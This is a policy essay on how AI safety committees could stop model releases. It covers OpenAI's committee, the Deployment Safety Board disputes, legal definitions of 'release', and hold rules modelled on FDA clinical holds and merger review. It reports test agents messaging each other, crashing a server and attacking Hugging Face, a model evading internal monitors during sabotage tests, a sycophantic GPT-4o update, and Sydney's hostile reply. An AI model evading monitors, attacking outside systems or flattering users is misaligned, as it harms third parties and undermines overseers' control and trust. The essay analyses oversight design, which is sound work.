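The Hugging Face incident began in testing, before any release. Not For Private Gain's timeline includes several points when someone with authority over the tests could have stopped them. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents on separate tasks exchanging messages but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. KQED reported that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

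OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether anyone told the committee about these warnings at the time. The memorandum did not guarantee that committee members would hear of them. Kolter was entitled to the information the company's board received, but the decision on 27 June was operational, and such decisions may never reach a board.

The committee could probably have stopped the tests, though this is less clear. Its remit covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", and testing is part of development. Its approval right in paragraph 9 extends to the company's actions in the same field. Paragraph 11 mentions only halting releases, so management could argue that the committee had no power to stop an evaluation of an unreleased model. But paragraph 11 allows any measure up to barring a product, and suspending a test is milder than that. The contract may, however, contain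 a narrower definition.

A clearer clause would not have been enough, because a committee that meets to review major launches cannot supervise tests that run over a holiday weekend unless staff must report certain events to it immediately. A law that extended a committee's power to internal deployment and testing would therefore need to name the events that trigger a report, such as a model reaching an outside system, and let the chair order a temporary stop without waiting for a meeting.

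According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent that left itself...*, OpenAI was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and the committee. The committee's members may therefore have had to examine a failure of their own oversight. That is why the outside advisers matter, as does the separate investigation that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published in August.

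### Since September 2026

OpenAI has since met one of its outstanding obligations, the requirement in paragraph 14 to find, within a year, a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment work until 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He also joined the committee, and is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* dismissed the appointment as the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. The appointment made more difference to the committee, where two of the five members now have no vote on the company's board if the four earlier members have all stayed.

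Christiano is also unlikely to reassure the public for OpenAI's sake. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that people should judge developers by behaviour they can verify from outside.

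The committee has given them little to verify. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, on 3 September, six days before Christiano's appointment and eight days after publishing its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch discloses that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. If any release called for the committee's explicit approval, this one did, yet the overview does not mention the committee. The members may well have reviewed Astra thoroughly, but readers of the overview cannot tell whether they did, whether they asked for changes or whether any of them objected. A published record of the committee's decisions would answer these questions and show what part the members had in OpenAI's later cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

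OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could have supplied some of this information. Paragraph 17 requires a report at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain expected the first around the anniversary of the restructuring in late October. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. The paragraph does not say that the report must cover the committee, so a report published on time might still have left out the committee's decisions. The outside assessors who began working inside OpenAI in November could also help if they report to the committee, because they could then give it evidence that does not pass through management.

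### Who could sue if management ignored a halt

If the committee ordered a halt and the company launched the model anyway, the Foundation would have the most direct claim, because its contract with the company creates the approval right. It could ask a judge for an injunction or remove the company's directors. But the Foundation's board would normally decide whether to act, and most of its members are also directors of the company they would be suing. Whether Kolter and his colleagues could hire lawyers and sue in the Foundation's name would depend on documents that OpenAI has not published. A Delaware court might also ask whether the contract takes too much power from the company's board, an issue that arose in the Moelis case.

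California's Attorney General could sue under the memorandum in San Francisco. He would have to prove only that the committee had ordered a halt and the company had defied it, not that the model was dangerous. But the Foundation is the only OpenAI entity party to the memorandum, so his simplest claim would be that the Foundation had failed to preserve the committee's authority. He would then have to persuade the judge to act against the company through the Foundation's control of it. He would also have to learn of the halt in time, and without an override notice he might depend on a leak or a call from a committee member. Bonta's lawsuit over OpenAI's testing practices shows that he is willing to take the company to court, though he filed it months after the incident.

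Jennings could act separately. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the state's attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain argues that either attorney general could also intervene if the committee itself allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. That claim would be much harder to win, because a judge would have to examine the members' motives and probably the risk too.

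Private plaintiffs have much weaker prospects. The company's investors would seldom want to block a profitable launch, and members of the public are not parties to either agreement. Musk did get a charitable-trust claim to trial, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that he sought up to $134 billion and Altman's removal. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI and that Musk planned to appeal. The verdict came almost two years after he filed the case in 2024, far too late to stop a model release.

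## The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board: what counts as a release

Witnesses in *Musk v. Altman* also testified about an older review body, the Deployment Safety Board, which a company could bypass without openly defying it. The board was a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI whose job was to review OpenAI's models before deployment. Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on the public in India before the board had reviewed it. A year later, OpenAI's executives gave conflicting accounts of whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go to the board.

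### How the board worked

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's procedures in 2021, according to a paper Microsoft (2023) prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment presumably meant putting the model into another product, such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Staff wrote up the risks they had found, the results of adversarial tests and the steps they had taken in response. Microsoft then ran a separate review of its own product.

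Microsoft's description of the board does not define "release" or "deployment". It also mentions no power to forbid a launch and no consequence for skipping the review, although former directors and employees described the board's approval as necessary. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board of directors until November 2023, testified that the safety board's review methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running report on the trial.

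### The test in India

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board evaluated it. She did not think the model itself was very dangerous but, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), thought the company needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were still low. Under cross-examination, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI.

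Microsoft's account of the Indian tests changed. In early 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, later told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft eventually confirmed that they had, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. The first statement may still have been true, though incomplete. If the trial started with older models and later switched to GPT-4, the people running it could have considered it a single continuous test, even though the safety board would have considered the switch a new deployment.

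Madhyamam also reported that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. This is hard to reconcile with the same article's statement that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time, unless the advice came from staff below the leadership.

To its users, the test was a working product. In November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not authenticate the exchange, and it is unclear which model produced it, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI #16* that the test had permanent effects because it put the idea of Sydney into later models' training data. The far more famous Sydney conversations of February 2023 probably contributed more to that, but he is right that a company can end a public test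 without being able to erase every trace of it.

Altman briefed OpenAI's directors for hours in December 2022 without mentioning India. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about the "breach" by chance from an employee as she left. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that it was "kind of completely ignored". Altman also told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the safety board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account. One of the unapproved features let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data.

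Only weeks earlier, the directors had not known in advance about a larger launch, that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI called a "research preview". Toner said in 2024 that they learned about it from Twitter, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 as a cheaper, more up-to-date model that could take in far more text at once. It could reasonably count as a new model or as an improved GPT-4, and nothing public suggests that the safety board had a rule for deciding which.

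Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared the model to skip the board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel, who said he did not know where Altman had got that impression. AI Directory, a website that lists AI tools, reported that Murati then made sure the model went through the board.

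OpenAI has called the matter "not a big deal". Its lawyers also weakened the evidence from Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, who had included the episode in a memo to the directors shortly before they dismissed Altman. Under questioning in 2025, he conceded that everything he knew about it came from Murati, that he had never asked Kwon, and that he did not know whether the board had reviewed the model. Murati's testimony is first-hand and Kwon's written reply supports it, so Altman's statement was probably wrong. It is harder to establish whether Altman lied or misunderstood a conversation with a lawyer, and the jury's verdict for OpenAI did not depend on it.

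Lawmakers can't rely on every company having an executive as persistent as Murati. If a committee's power starts at "release", managers can avoid it by calling a deployment a test, a preview or an update, and they may sincerely believe the label. The law therefore has to define "release" by what the company does with the model.

### Seven possible triggers

The earliest practical trigger for review is the end of training. It would cover a model before anyone used it, including one the company never intended to sell. But the committee would meet before engineers had built many of the safeguards it has to judge, and it would miss anything that went wrong during training. Developers also keep training models after launch, so a company could claim that training had not ended.

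Internal deployment is a better moment for review, because that is when employees start relying on the model and may connect it to the company's code and computers. A review at this point would cover a model that does research inside the company for months before launch. Management could avoid the review by describing use by thousands of employees as a long test. The tests that led to the Hugging Face incident might also not count as internal deployment, since OpenAI was evaluating the model rather than using it for ordinary work.

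A rule requiring committee approval before limited partner access would have covered the India case, and would cover a launch restricted to selected companies, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026. The rule needs an exception for outside safety testers, or the committee would have to approve a model before it could get the evidence for that decision. A company could easily abuse the exception by calling a business partner a tester. A partner may also start with real testing and then give its own customers access to the model.

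If a public preview triggered a review, a company could not avoid one by calling a launch to everyone a "beta". It could still admit people from a waiting list in groups and claim at each stage that access was private. A threshold based on the number of users would encourage this, and even a small group is a risk if one member wants help with a weapon.

General availability is easy to date because the company announces it, but it is also the easiest trigger to postpone. Google kept the beta label on Gmail for five years, and an AI developer could do the same while millions of people used its model. If a committee met only at general availability, most of the harm it was meant to prevent could already have happened.

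Material modification covers changes to a model that is already on sale. Without it, a developer could obtain approval for a cautious model and then alter it. Deciding what is material is difficult because a developer can divide one large change into ten small ones, or change the model's tools, filters or the standing instructions it receives before each conversation without changing its parameters. A rule based only on the computing power used for retraining would miss all of these.

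The last possible trigger is open-weight release. It justifies a separate review even if the committee has already approved the same model as an online service, because outsiders can strip safeguards from a downloaded copy and the developer cannot withdraw it. This trigger does not cover models that stay on the company's servers. A company might also avoid it by giving the parameters to approved researchers and saying that it had not published them. Meta did this with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and somebody leaked the files online within about a week.

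### What the laws say

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, alter or copy the model, or build it into another program. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The exclusion protects outside testing, but a company could try to claim it for a large public trial, since nearly every preview collects feedback.

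The law's transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment of a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified". It does not count internal use as deployment, but a large developer's safety framework must cover extensive internal use, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks.

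GPT-4 probably used too little computing power for SB 53 to cover it. For a larger model in the same situation, OpenAI's handover to Microsoft would count as the deployment, unless its main purpose was evaluation. Microsoft would have no new duty under SB 53 when it later offered the model to Indian users, because the reporting duty falls on the company that trained the model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined deployment more widely, to include a developer's own use of a frontier model, except use needed to develop or test it.

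The main release event in the European Union's AI Act is "placing on the market", which means "the first making available" of an AI system or general-purpose model "on the Union market". Making available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the customer pays. A free preview therefore counts, as does access through a programming interface or a download. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

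The European definition has two large gaps for a safety committee. It does not cover a launch confined to India, which would be outside the Union market. It also counts only the first supply, so an update to a model already on sale is not normally a new placing on the market. The Act defines "substantial modification" only for AI systems, not for the general-purpose models underneath them. Guidelines from the European Commission in 2025 generally treat a provider's later work on its model as part of the same model's life. The provider must keep assessing and reducing serious risks throughout that life, but an update does not create a new date before which somebody must give approval.

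The draft Great American AI Act follows California more closely. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, describes a report due "before, or concurrently with, deploying any new frontier model" and a safety framework that covers "both internal and external deployment decisions". It lists "material modification" and "substantial modification" as separate defined terms but does not include their definitions.

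SB 53 uses "material modification" for a change to a developer's safety framework and "substantially modified" for a change to a model. If the federal drafters kept California's usage, "material modification" would refer to changes to the framework, and a safety committee would care about "substantial modification" instead. A statute that gave a committee power over modified models would need to define "substantial modification" by what changes in the model's behaviour or safeguards.

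All three texts probably treat a public preview as deployment, whatever the company calls it. Only the American ones expressly bring internal deployment decisions into a safety framework. None requires a developer to wait for an internal committee. The two American reporting duties allow publication on launch day, which is too late for a committee that wants to object.

### Two launches in 2025

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models applied in spring 2025, but two events from that spring show how the definitions would work.

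On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day, which took about a day. OpenAI later said that automated tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision.

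A trigger based on general availability or "placing on the market" would have missed the update, since GPT-4o had been on sale for almost a year. Under SB 53's wording, the update would count only if OpenAI had "substantially modified" the model. OpenAI had expected a subtle change and did not announce it in advance, so it could have argued in good faith that the modification was not substantial. The update still had a large effect on users, so a definition should not depend on how much work went into an update or what its developers expected.

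A better trigger for review might not have been enough, because SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, and a committee that checked the update only for weapons or hacking skills could have approved it quickly. The useful evidence was the testers' unease. OpenAI later promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as possible reasons to block a launch.

Google's case concerned the label "experimental", under which it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. The model was at first available mainly to paying subscribers and developers, and Google opened it to free users within days. Google did not publish a model card at launch, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's tests and limits. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would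 publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April and made the model generally available in June.

Google's explanation is reasonable if an experimental release reaches few people while the company is still learning how the model behaves. It is much weaker once anyone with a free account can use the model. Under SB 53's definition, Google would have deployed the model on 25 March, because third parties could use it, and the report would have been due that day. Google could have argued that the main purpose was evaluation, but selling access to subscribers would have undermined that argument. Under the European definition, the price and the label would not have mattered if Google offered the model in the Union.

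### A definition that a committee could use

A statute could define a release as any of these events, whatever the company calls it and wherever the users are:

- employees first use a model for ordinary work, outside the team that builds and tests it;
- anyone outside the company first gets access to the model, from the developer or from a partner;
- anyone outside the company first gets a copy of the model's parameters;
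- the developer or a partner changes the parameters, tools, standing instructions or safeguards of a model already in use.

The first three events would require a full review, though the committee could approve several at once if the evidence covered them all. For a change to an existing model, the developer would send the committee a short notice with its test results and any objections from testers. The committee would then have two working days to demand a full review.

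Outside testers would be exempt only if a contract named them, limited them to testing and barred them from offering the model to anyone else. A developer could withdraw a model or make an urgent safety repair without waiting for approval, but would have to notify the committee within a day. Without that exception, OpenAI would have needed permission before undoing the GPT-4o update. If management and the committee disagreed about whether something was a release, it would count as one until a regulator or court decided otherwise. Under that rule, the disputed GPT-4 Turbo deployment would have needed a review.

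Under this definition, the Indian test would have needed a full review because members of the public used the model through a partner. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed a full review before 25 March. The GPT-4o update would have needed a notice, and people with the power to stop it would have heard the testers' doubts, though they might still have allowed the release.

The wider definition of a release makes the committee much busier. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly the model's first year. Suppose a developer has three models, each with one internal deployment, one public launch and five updates a year. If the committee's power began only at general availability, it would carry out three full reviews a year. Under the wider definition, it would carry out six and receive 15 notices. If it demanded a full review after one notice in five, the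 total would rise to nine, three times as many as under the narrower definition.

Developers adjust instructions and filters constantly, so covering smaller changes would add to the notices. To reduce the load, the committee could agree in advance on a range of acceptable test results. The developer would only have to log changes that stayed within that range, and the committee would check their combined effect every month. Part-time directors would still need their own staff to do this work, and each notice would delay an ordinary improvement by two days.

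## Drug trials and mergers: holds that run on a clock

Once the law has defined a release, it has to specify how long a committee can stop one and what happens when the time runs out. American regulators have decades of experience with both questions in drug trials and company mergers. These are only analogies, because a government agency with its own lawyers imposes the delay, rather than a group of directors inside the company. But the companies are usually in a hurry, and there are good figures on how often agencies delay them and for how long.

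### How the FDA stops a drug trial

American law forbids companies from shipping a drug across state lines unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people therefore needs an exemption, requested by filing an investigational new drug application. The applicant, called the sponsor, may be a company, a university or a single doctor.

The sponsor then waits for the application to take effect. Under the FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a manual for the agency's drug reviewers, this happens 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects.

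The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. Only the director of the reviewing division can impose a hold, but can do so by telephone. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, staff must first try to resolve the problem with the sponsor. Within 30 days of the start of the hold, the agency must send a letter explaining its reasons and the steps the sponsor must take. A full hold stops every trial under the application, while a partial hold stops only some trials or part of one.

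The FDA cannot impose a hold for any reason it likes. The regulation, 21 CFR 312.42, lists the permitted grounds, which the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* summarises. For a phase 1 trial, the first and usually smallest test in people, the FDA can impose a hold if:

- the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the investigators lack the training or experience to run it;
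- the brochure that tells investigators about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the application does not contain enough information to assess the risks;
- the trial concerns a life-threatening disease and, with some exceptions, shuts out men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or offspring.

For later trials, the FDA can also object that the design clearly cannot meet the trial's own objectives.

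A sponsor gains nothing by withholding data until the 30 days run out, because missing information is itself grounds for a hold.

To end a hold, the sponsor must send a response that addresses every fault listed in the letter. If staff think the response is incomplete, they have 14 days to tell the sponsor, and no further deadline applies. If it is complete, the FDA has 30 days to lift, change or keep the hold. In the rare case that the agency misses that deadline, the manual requires staff to contact the sponsor and explain how far the review has progressed, but the trial stays on hold.

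An FDA hold on a drug trial has no end date. A trial can begin if the FDA doesn't respond to the application, but once the agency imposes a hold, the trial stays stopped until the agency lifts it. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the agency may class the application as inactive. A sponsor who disagrees can ask the FDA to reconsider through its ombudsman and a formal dispute procedure, or sue.

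### How often the FDA uses holds, and how long they last

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. Problems with the clinical plan contributed to 67 of the holds, drug quality to 60, and animal toxicology to 39, with many applications having more than one fault. Only five of the 67 clinical cases involved a known danger that the sponsor had failed to address. In most of the others, the plan lacked safeguards, such as a rule for when to stop giving a patient the drug.

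Sixty-four of the 125 applications came off hold within a year, after a median of 111 days. The quickest took 32 days and the slowest 341. The sponsors of the other 61 were still waiting after a year or had withdrawn.

Hold rates vary widely between years and between parts of the FDA. Its centre for biological products, which include vaccines and gene therapies, put 26% of applications on hold in fiscal year 2021 but only 8.4% in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). At the drug centre, the number of holds rose for a time, reaching 380 in fiscal year 2022, the most in 12 years, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023). Of those, 121 were partial.

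A safety committee that carried out six full reviews a year and imposed holds at the drug centre's 2013 rate would stop a release about once every two years. The comparison is loose, but holds that rare need not paralyse a company.

### The merger clock

Before 1976, American companies often completed a merger before the competition authorities had examined it properly. Even when the government later proved in court that a merger was illegal, judges were often unwilling to break up the combined company. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* recounts that Congress passed the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act to let the authorities examine mergers before they were completed. An open-weight release is even harder to undo than a merger, because a judge can at least try to split up a company but nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

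The parties to a large enough deal must notify both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ). They must then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale, and face daily fines if they close early. One of the agencies takes the case and can end the wait early, let it run out, or send each company a second request, which is a long demand for documents and data. After a second request, the companies cannot close until they have "substantially complied" and, in most cases, a further 30 days have passed. They can also agree with the agency to wait longer.

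The system differs most from a clinical hold at the end of that second period. The companies can then close the deal unless a court has ordered them not to, according to the FTC's guide to the process. An agency that wants to block a merger has to ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction, which stops it until a full hearing decides whether the merger is lawful.

Most deals do not receive a second request. Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal year 2025, and the law allowed a second request in 1,944 of them. The agencies issued 41, or 2.1%. Over the ten years to 2025, the annual rate stayed between 1.6% and 3.0%.

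For the few companies that receive a second request, the review usually lasts much longer than the two 30-day waiting periods. Akin Gump's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's survey of publicly disclosed cases, found that investigations ending in the first half of 2026 had lasted 9.1 months on average, down from a peak of 13.1 months in the third quarter of 2025. The firm appears to count from the announcement or signing of the deal, so its figures include some time before the companies notified regulators. But the law also makes long delays easy. The second period does not begin until the companies have produced what may be a very large number of documents, and many would rather agree to wait than be sued.

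Regulators usually let delayed deals go ahead. In Akin Gump's breakdown for that half-year, 14 of the 16 investigations ended with the deal cleared to close, seven of them after a settlement.

When the agencies go to court, they don't always win. In August 2025 the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences' purchase of JenaValve, because the two were the only companies running clinical trials of a particular kind of heart valve device. A judge granted a preliminary injunction and the companies abandoned the deal. A few months earlier, the FTC had sued to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. The judge in that case ruled against the FTC, although the suit led the companies to sell part of a competing business.

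### Who has to go to court

Under a clinical hold, the sponsor has to produce the evidence needed to resume the trial, and if the FDA still refuses to lift the hold, the sponsor has to sue. Regenxbio, a gene therapy company, sued in November 2019, arguing that the FDA had imposed holds on a treatment for eye disease without warning or a reasoned explanation. The agency lifted the hold in January 2020. The suit may have sped up that decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

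In a merger the agency has to act. If it does nothing, the deal closes.

The default on expiry therefore largely determines which side has to act. If the law still bars the release when a safety committee's hold runs out, management has to persuade the committee or a judge to allow it. If the law instead allows the release, the committee has to get a court order before the launch. The FTC regularly seeks such orders, but three part-time directors probably could not manage it, so a merger-style default suits a committee only if a regulator is willing to bring the case.

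Drug sponsors also have a reason to respect a clinical hold because they will later need the FDA's approval to sell the drug, and a sponsor that defied the agency during a trial would be unlikely to get a favorable review. An AI developer that defies its own safety committee can sell the model the same day. The committee's hold would therefore need stronger legal backing than a clinical hold to be as effective when the developer is under pressure to meet a release date.

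### OpenAI's rule for missed deadlines

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law. It proposed that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the centre had the expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

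Congress would set a time limit for the evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or another resource, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary that takes its title from the blueprint, objects that this rule reverses the usual logic of precaution, because it constrains developers least when CAISI is most overloaded. Khan proposes either funding the centre well enough to keep up or replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

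The FDA's first 30 days and both merger periods also end in automatic permission, so it is not strange in itself. The difference is what the reviewer can do before time runs out.

| Deadline | What the reviewer can do in time | What follows if the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New drug trial: 30 days from filing | Impose a hold, including for missing information | The trial may begin |
| Response to a clinical hold: 30 days from a complete response | Lift, change or keep the hold | The trial stays barred |
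| Merger: 30 days from filing | Send a second request, which extends the wait | The deal may close |
| Merger after a second request: usually 30 days from substantial compliance | Ask a court to stop the deal | The deal may close |
| OpenAI's blueprint: a period for Congress to set | Report findings and recommend safeguards | The developer may release the model |

OpenAI's blueprint borrows the default that a developer may proceed when the review period ends, but omits the powers that make this default tolerable for drug trials and mergers. The FDA can impose a hold because it lacks information, and a merger agency can send a second request. CAISI could do neither. The blueprint also has no exception for a developer that causes the delay, so a developer could use up CAISI's time by, for example, giving evaluators poor access to the model, and then launch.

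Khan's extension would fix only part of this, by giving CAISI time to finish. The developer could still release the model after a damning report, because the blueprint gives nobody the power to stop it. When CAISI misses the deadline, the public therefore loses only a published evaluation. Khan thinks the lack of that power does real harm to safety, but accepts that OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to let a single government censor block a company's launch.

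OpenAI's concern about a slow evaluator is also fair. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, put CAISI's budget at $15 million and considered that too little for it to assess models systematically. An evaluator with too little money and no deadline could hold up every frontier release in the country. Sexton still wanted a mandatory review that could block a model, provided that any decision to block was "time-bound and reversible" as far as possible. Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published one that went further and would have let the government block or reverse deployments that failed its tests.

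In August, Sexton pointed out that neither of the two leading House bills, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, required anyone to decide before launch whether a model should be blocked. A safety committee with the power to hold a release could fill that gap, at least until the government had an evaluator with enough staff.

### Do deadlines lead to rushed reviews?

The FDA's critics think its 30-day limit distorts its decisions. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, told Pink Sheet that the agency may start asking questions on the 29th day, and that people suspect it of doing so to buy time. Peter Marks, who then ran the biologics centre, attributed the number of holds on cell and gene therapies partly to inexperienced sponsors and applications missing important pieces, but acknowledged that his staff's workload was also a factor.

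If the critics are right, the deadline has made the FDA quicker to refuse rather than more careless about what it allows. A reviewer who runs out of time and can impose a hold will tend to do so, which delays the sponsor. Under OpenAI's blueprint, an evaluator in the same position would have to allow the release, and the public would bear the risk. The objection to short deadlines is therefore much weaker where the reviewer can impose a hold.

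The better remedy is to start the review earlier. Christopher Joneckis, the FDA official whose figures RAPS reported, attributed the fall in biologics holds to early meetings with sponsors, staff training and new procedures for imposing holds. He was praising his own agency's reforms, and the rate could also have fallen because reviewers became more lenient. Still, early meetings are a plausible cause, because so many of the drug centre's holds in 2013 concerned gaps that sponsors could have filled in advance.

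In September 2026, the FDA took this further by opening a pilot scheme in which its staff review parts of an application as the sponsor finishes them (FDA, 2026). Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Makes Case for Overhauling Early Clinical Development to Reclaim US Leadership* (2026) explains that the 30-day clock starts only when the last part arrives. It is too early for results. A safety committee could likewise read test results as staff produce them, so that only the last evidence would be new when the formal clock started.

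The same article shows that even a regulator with a strong legal power faces competitive pressure. The head of the biologics centre defended the pilot partly by saying that phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States but only nine months in China. He also complained that sponsors, fearing a hold, submit more data than the agency needs. A committee that can impose holds should expect management to do the same, so the law could require a short summary that lists every failed test.

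### When a hold turns into a veto

Scheineson's other complaint was that some trials never come off hold, even after four or five rounds of questions. The 2013 figures are consistent with this: nearly half of the applications on hold had not resumed within a year. That isn't evidence that the FDA abused its power, since some of those drugs were presumably too dangerous to test and some sponsors may have lacked the money to fix the fault. But an open-ended hold can end a project without anyone having decided to end it.

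That risk is greater for an AI model than for a drug. A drug often takes ten years or more to reach the market, so a hold of 111 days is a small part of its development. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a model held for 111 days might be out of date before anybody could buy it, and a hold without an end date would in effect be a veto.

Giving a committee a veto is defensible, but lawmakers who want one should grant it openly and decide who can review it. If they want only a delay, they have to limit it in a way that neither side can exploit. A fixed limit alone lets management wait the committee out. The merger rule prevents this by tying the second period to the companies' compliance, but it also lets an agency prolong the process by requesting a lot of information.

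### Rules for a committee's hold

A statute could take its grounds from the FDA and its time limit, with some changes, from merger law.

The FDA's rule that one official can order a hold by telephone would be worth copying. The committee's chair could order a temporary stop alone, but it would lapse after three days unless a majority of the members confirmed it.

Most of the FDA's grounds for a hold would also suit a safety committee. The committee could impose a hold if the release would expose people to an unreasonable risk of severe harm, if the risk report was misleading or incomplete, if the members lacked information they needed to judge the risk, or if the company's tests could not serve their intended purpose. Under the FDA's manual, reviewers should not raise deficiencies at this early stage that belong in the review of an application to sell the drug. A committee needs a similar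 limit, so that it cannot stop a model because its members dislike the price or the business strategy.

The committee would give its reasons in writing within two days of the vote, with a single list of what management must do. It could add to the list only if new evidence turned up. It could also impose a partial hold, for example by letting vetted business customers use the model while the public waits.

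A hold would last 30 days, and the committee could extend it once for another 30. Neither period would end less than seven days after the committee received a complete response from management, so management could not wait out a hold by not responding. If the committee did not answer a complete response by the end of the period, the release could go ahead.

If the committee still objected when the extension ended, the full board could override it, but only after giving a regulator ten days' notice. The regulator could use that time to ask a court for an injunction. As under the merger rule, the burden of going to court would fall on a public body that is able to litigate.

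### A 30-day hold with one extension

The company from the first section plans to launch on 1 June, but testers have got past its safeguard against biological weapons. A rival will launch on 8 June.

On 25 May the chair stops the release. Two of the three members confirm the hold on 27 May, and management has the written reasons by 29 May. The committee wants a repair that withstands the original attack and a week of new attempts by outside testers. The first hold period runs to 24 June.

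Engineers finish the repair on 15 June, and management sends the committee the test results that day. On 20 June the outside testers find another way past the safeguard. The committee rejects the response on 22 June and extends the hold to 24 July, which it can do only once.

Management sends a second repair on 6 July. If it works, the committee lifts the hold on 13 July and the company launches the next day, about six weeks late and five weeks behind its rival.

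The default matters when the committee or management fails to act. If the committee never answers management's second response, the hold ends on 24 July and the company may launch. Under the FDA's rule, the model would stay barred, and the members could block it permanently by never meeting. If management never sends a second response, the hold continues past 24 July, whereas a simple 60-day limit would let the company launch with the hole still open.

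The hardest case arises when the committee considers a second repair in time and rejects it. On 24 July the extension ends, the full board votes to override and the company notifies the regulator. The earliest lawful launch is 3 August, nine weeks after the original date. If the regulator goes to court, it has to prove that the danger justifies an injunction, and it may lose, as the FTC did in the Surmodics merger case.

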